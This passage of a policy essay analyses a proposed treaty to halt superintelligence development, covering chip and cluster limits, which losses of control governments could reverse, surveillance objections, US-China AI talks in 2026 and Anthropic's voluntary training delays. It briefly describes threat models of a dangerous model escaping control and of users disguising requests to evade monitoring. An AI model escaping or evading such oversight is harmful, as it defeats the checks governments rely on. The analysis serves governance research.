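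It also undermines the treaty's restrictions on chips. The treaty lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. METR's findings make that assumption doubtful for the strongest models of late 2026. Once running a model can advance AI research, inspectors have to check what people use models for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. They could screen users' requests and the model's answers, or let chips run only approved models. But users can disguise their requests, and inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

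The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters looks too high for such a world. A legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Barnett puts the best downloadable models at about 1,000 gigabytes, so the cluster could probably run one of them. If such a model could do useful AI research, governments would have to lower the limit to a size that Scher and colleagues expect to be very hard to enforce.

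Automating AI research would probably make the treaty harder to enforce on balance, but it would help regulators in some ways. Monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist, and inspectors could use AI to review more code than any human team could read. Research would also depend more directly on hardware, since every additional automated researcher needs computing power. Governments could then restrict research by controlling chips, but only if they could find even small clusters.

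### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett examines 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could recover from each.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new approaches that need less training compute; the creation of a dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can spread by itself |
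| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; better methods for scattered training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
| Possible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

All the losses in the top row involve knowledge or software. Governments might find scattered chips at great expense, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. The most lasting damage would therefore come from research, which people usually consider too hard to regulate.

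Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, greatly help to build another model that would, or be modified to do either. Preventing its training is much easier than containing it afterwards, because a finished model needs so few chips to run. Deleting it is also unreliable, because training spreads copies of the model over many chips and developers save more copies along the way. A developer could secretly extract one, and it has better access to the hardware than an outside thief. Even an honest government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

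If somebody published such a model, containment might become impossible. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to AI that had escaped control, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so Barnett recommends that governments prepare early. They could track existing chips, keep chipmaking machines out of countries that might refuse inspections, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also require companies to report how far they have automated AI research. These steps would not stop anyone from developing AI, and several would help even a government that never wanted a halt.

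### Objections to the treaty

The treaty's research restrictions would have governments watch thousands of people who had broken no law. Officials could track where these people worked, monitor their work computers, and require some of them to work in secure rooms without their own phones. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The treaty adds to this risk by restricting research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, a phrase that leaves a lot to interpretation. The head of the technical body could also change the boundary immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk.

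In response, Scher proposes automating most of the monitoring and involving people only when something looks wrong. The treaty's supporters can also argue that unrestricted research would eventually lead to surveillance of home computers, which would affect far more people. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that superintelligence must be stopped, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts the danger. In the United States, the restrictions on publishing would still face the free-speech objections that defeated the licences for encryption code.

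Other critics worry about the power the treaty would give to two governments, one of them authoritarian. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. That would be worse if it is likely to happen soon. But if superintelligence is many decades away, the treaty would create a dangerous concentration of power now to prevent one that may never arise.

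The treaty would also deprive the world of any benefits more advanced AI could bring. Scher and colleagues accept this, but point out that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Continued access to existing models is less certain than it was in 2025. If the strongest ones can already speed up AI research, governments might have to restrict them too.

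Scher considers secret data centres the greatest challenge for verification, and Barnett adds that even a state that complies with the treaty might be unable to prove it without opening its military sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a hidden state project with many researchers and chips, but acknowledge that the agencies could miss a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware.

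The draft makes this problem worse than it needs to be. A country that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but the council must approve it unanimously. At first only the United States and China would sit on the council, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse, although no country has ever used this kind of inspection. Scher's later paper suggests following the convention's rule for searches, which would make the treaty more credible but harder for either government to accept.

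### US-China talks and Anthropic's voluntary limits

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in six stages, starting with talks and information sharing. Negotiations on limits for training, chips and research would begin in the third stage.

The United States and China have taken a few early steps. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The second stage of Scher and colleagues' plan includes a similar channel. But President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was at least a year ahead of China and wanted to stay there.

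The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In a broader account from China's state news agency, Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports.

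The agreement concerns how armies use AI, and neither government has said it limits training, chips or research. Bessent said it would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI safety while they compete, but they are far from accepting inspectors in each other's data centres.

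Some critics would reject the treaty even if it could work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The treaty would also bind China, so the last objection mainly concerns whether inspectors could catch a Chinese violation. The disagreement about safety is more fundamental, because Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

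Amodei does want to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic will also assess whether important new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training, and that it plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its methods. These voluntary restrictions on research resemble some of the measures on Scher's list.

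As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the gap between models, but the effect is probably small because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei also wants the law to limit how far companies use AI to build better AI, and to place independent evaluators inside them with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days, which can't be verified with satellite images or chip counts because the same chips would be running either way.
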